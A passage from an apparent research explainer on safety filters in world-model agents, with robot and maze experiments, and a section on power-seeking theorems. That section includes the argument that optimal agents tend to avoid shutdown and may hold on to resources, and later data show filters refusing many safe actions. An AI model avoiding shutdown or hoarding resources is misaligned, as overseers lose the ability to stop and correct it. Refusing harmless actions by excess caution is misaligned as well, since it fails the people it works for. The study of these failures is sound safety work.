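To repair the wax model, Kim and colleagues kept colour images as its only input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images contained no more information than before, with a mutual information score of 0.15, but the model's prediction score rose from 0.899 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect. This closed about half the gap to the model that receives infrared, which scored 0.986.

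The repaired model had learned which action to take, but its timing was still poor. Its safety filter took over at an average brightness of 0.52, earlier than the filter with infrared, and at much more variable temperatures. This is consistent with the agent now having a variable for temperature but remaining unsure of its value. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how that state changes.

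For the rice task, they kept the model unchanged and varied how much predicted risk the robot accepts. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spill-causing actions. The robot could accept a predicted spill probability of up to 0.24 with touch and up to 0.02 with colour images only. They then ran 50 trials for each combination of model and bottle.

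| | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

The new threshold made both models about equally safe, but the colour-only robot became safe by refusing nearly every pour, including 82% of the harmless ones. It poured almost as rarely from an empty bottle as from a full one, because changing the threshold didn't help it distinguish the two.

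In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the robot's caution while it is running. They trained DreamerV3 on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that makes the car go 1.5 times as fast. The model had no reason to represent slipperiness because it never encountered any in training. Existing safety filters let the car crash. Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions stayed low everywhere, much as it did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

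Cao and Bansal's method compares each predicted latent with the one the model infers from the next image. It bases its safety estimate on the worst latent within a certain distance of the next prediction, and increases that distance when recent predictions have been wrong. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew and the safety filter steered away in time.

This works because the car's motion reveals the slipperiness before the crash. In the worked example, the agent gets no such warning, because its first prediction error is the loss of L.

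### Keeping options open and seeking power

Waiting before a permanent act is one way to keep options open, and some researchers expect capable agents to do so whatever their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

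POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[ V\*_R(s) − R(s) ]

A state's power depends on the average, over many reward functions R, of V\*_R(s), the best return available from state s under R. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

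Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the argument with Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with death, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of count to conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down.

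The agent in this count sees the state and knows its reward function, and only the person predicting its behaviour is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher give a separate reason to keep options open, which comes from the agent's own uncertainty. An error in the agent's belief directly affects only this second reason.

In the worked example with L = 100, an agent with a correct filter waits at any belief between 0.10 and 0.99. If the filter doubles the log odds, the agent waits only when the evidence supports a belief between 0.25 and 0.91. Just above 0.91, it acts with a 9% risk of harm, although the best plan never accepts a risk above 1%. Some steps in the argument from this result to power-seeking are much better supported than others.

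| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Under most reward functions, optimal agents keep options open | Proved for finite, fully observable environments that meet certain symmetry conditions |
| Uncertainty about the hidden state gives a further reason to delay permanent acts | Proved for all-or-nothing choices and correct beliefs |
| Overconfidence weakens that further reason | Derived from the worked example |
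| Agents with overconfident world models therefore seek less power | Argument only |

A missing variable could have the same effect, though this too is an argument rather than a measured result. If the training data contain no case of anyone switching the agent off, the model's imagined rollouts never end that way, so the actor gains nothing by preventing it.

Even if the argument is right, a poor filter is a bad safeguard. The error that makes an agent less protective of its future options also makes it act too soon when the damage is permanent. Developers also have good reason to fix the error, since an agent with a better filter spills less rice. An agent that accepts shutdown only because its filter is overconfident might stop accepting it after an upgrade, so testers should repeat shutdown tests whenever the world model changes.

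Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions how much the power-seeking results predict. Thorstad argues that an agent could value options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity, and cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent with one particular reward function by counting reward functions. If designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same counting argument would imply that most agents would go there willingly.

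*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, so the tendency to seek power predicts nothing in many situations. According to the paper, the tendency should predict more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power. Neither criticism affects the worked example, which concerns a single agent with a known reward function.

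### Waiting too long

Underconfidence makes an agent delay an irreversible action longer than it should. If the filter halves the log odds, the agent in the worked example waits until the evidence supports a probability of 0.9999. As with needless looks, the loss is small if one wait reveals the state, but it can keep growing if each wait gives only unreliable evidence.

The agent loses even more if it can't wait and must either act or decline. With L = 100, it should act if p is above 0.91. If the evidence supports 0.97 but the filter returns 0.80, it declines and earns 0 instead of an expected 6.7. An underconfident agent might also keep running after its work is finished, or hold on to resources it no longer needs, because it is never sure enough to stop. This would look like power-seeking, but the cause would be a poor filter. No measurements of world-model agents support this inference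 yet.

Doing nothing can close off options. If the agent leaves the pan on the hotplate, the wax burns, so it keeps its options open by acting early. A cautious fallback has to suit the task, and "stop moving" is the wrong one here.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the drawbacks of caution when the latent lacks a variable. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze that contains one block. The camera images show the block, but the world model's latent omits it. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A safety filter that reads the world model's latent separated none of the pairs, while one that reads a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, separated 86%.

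They then set both safety filters to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions.

| The safety filter reads | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without the variable, the safety filter was generally too cautious but not cautious enough about the block. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no safety filter, but 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% for the other safety filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and the planner reached only 32% of its goals. These results come from one maze and one world model.

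Mootz and colleagues also prove that another encoder can recover information the world model's encoder dropped only if the observation contained it. The block was in the images, so a better encoder was enough. Images of an opaque bottle don't show its contents, so a robot needs another sensor or an action that reveals them, such as weighing the bottle before pouring.
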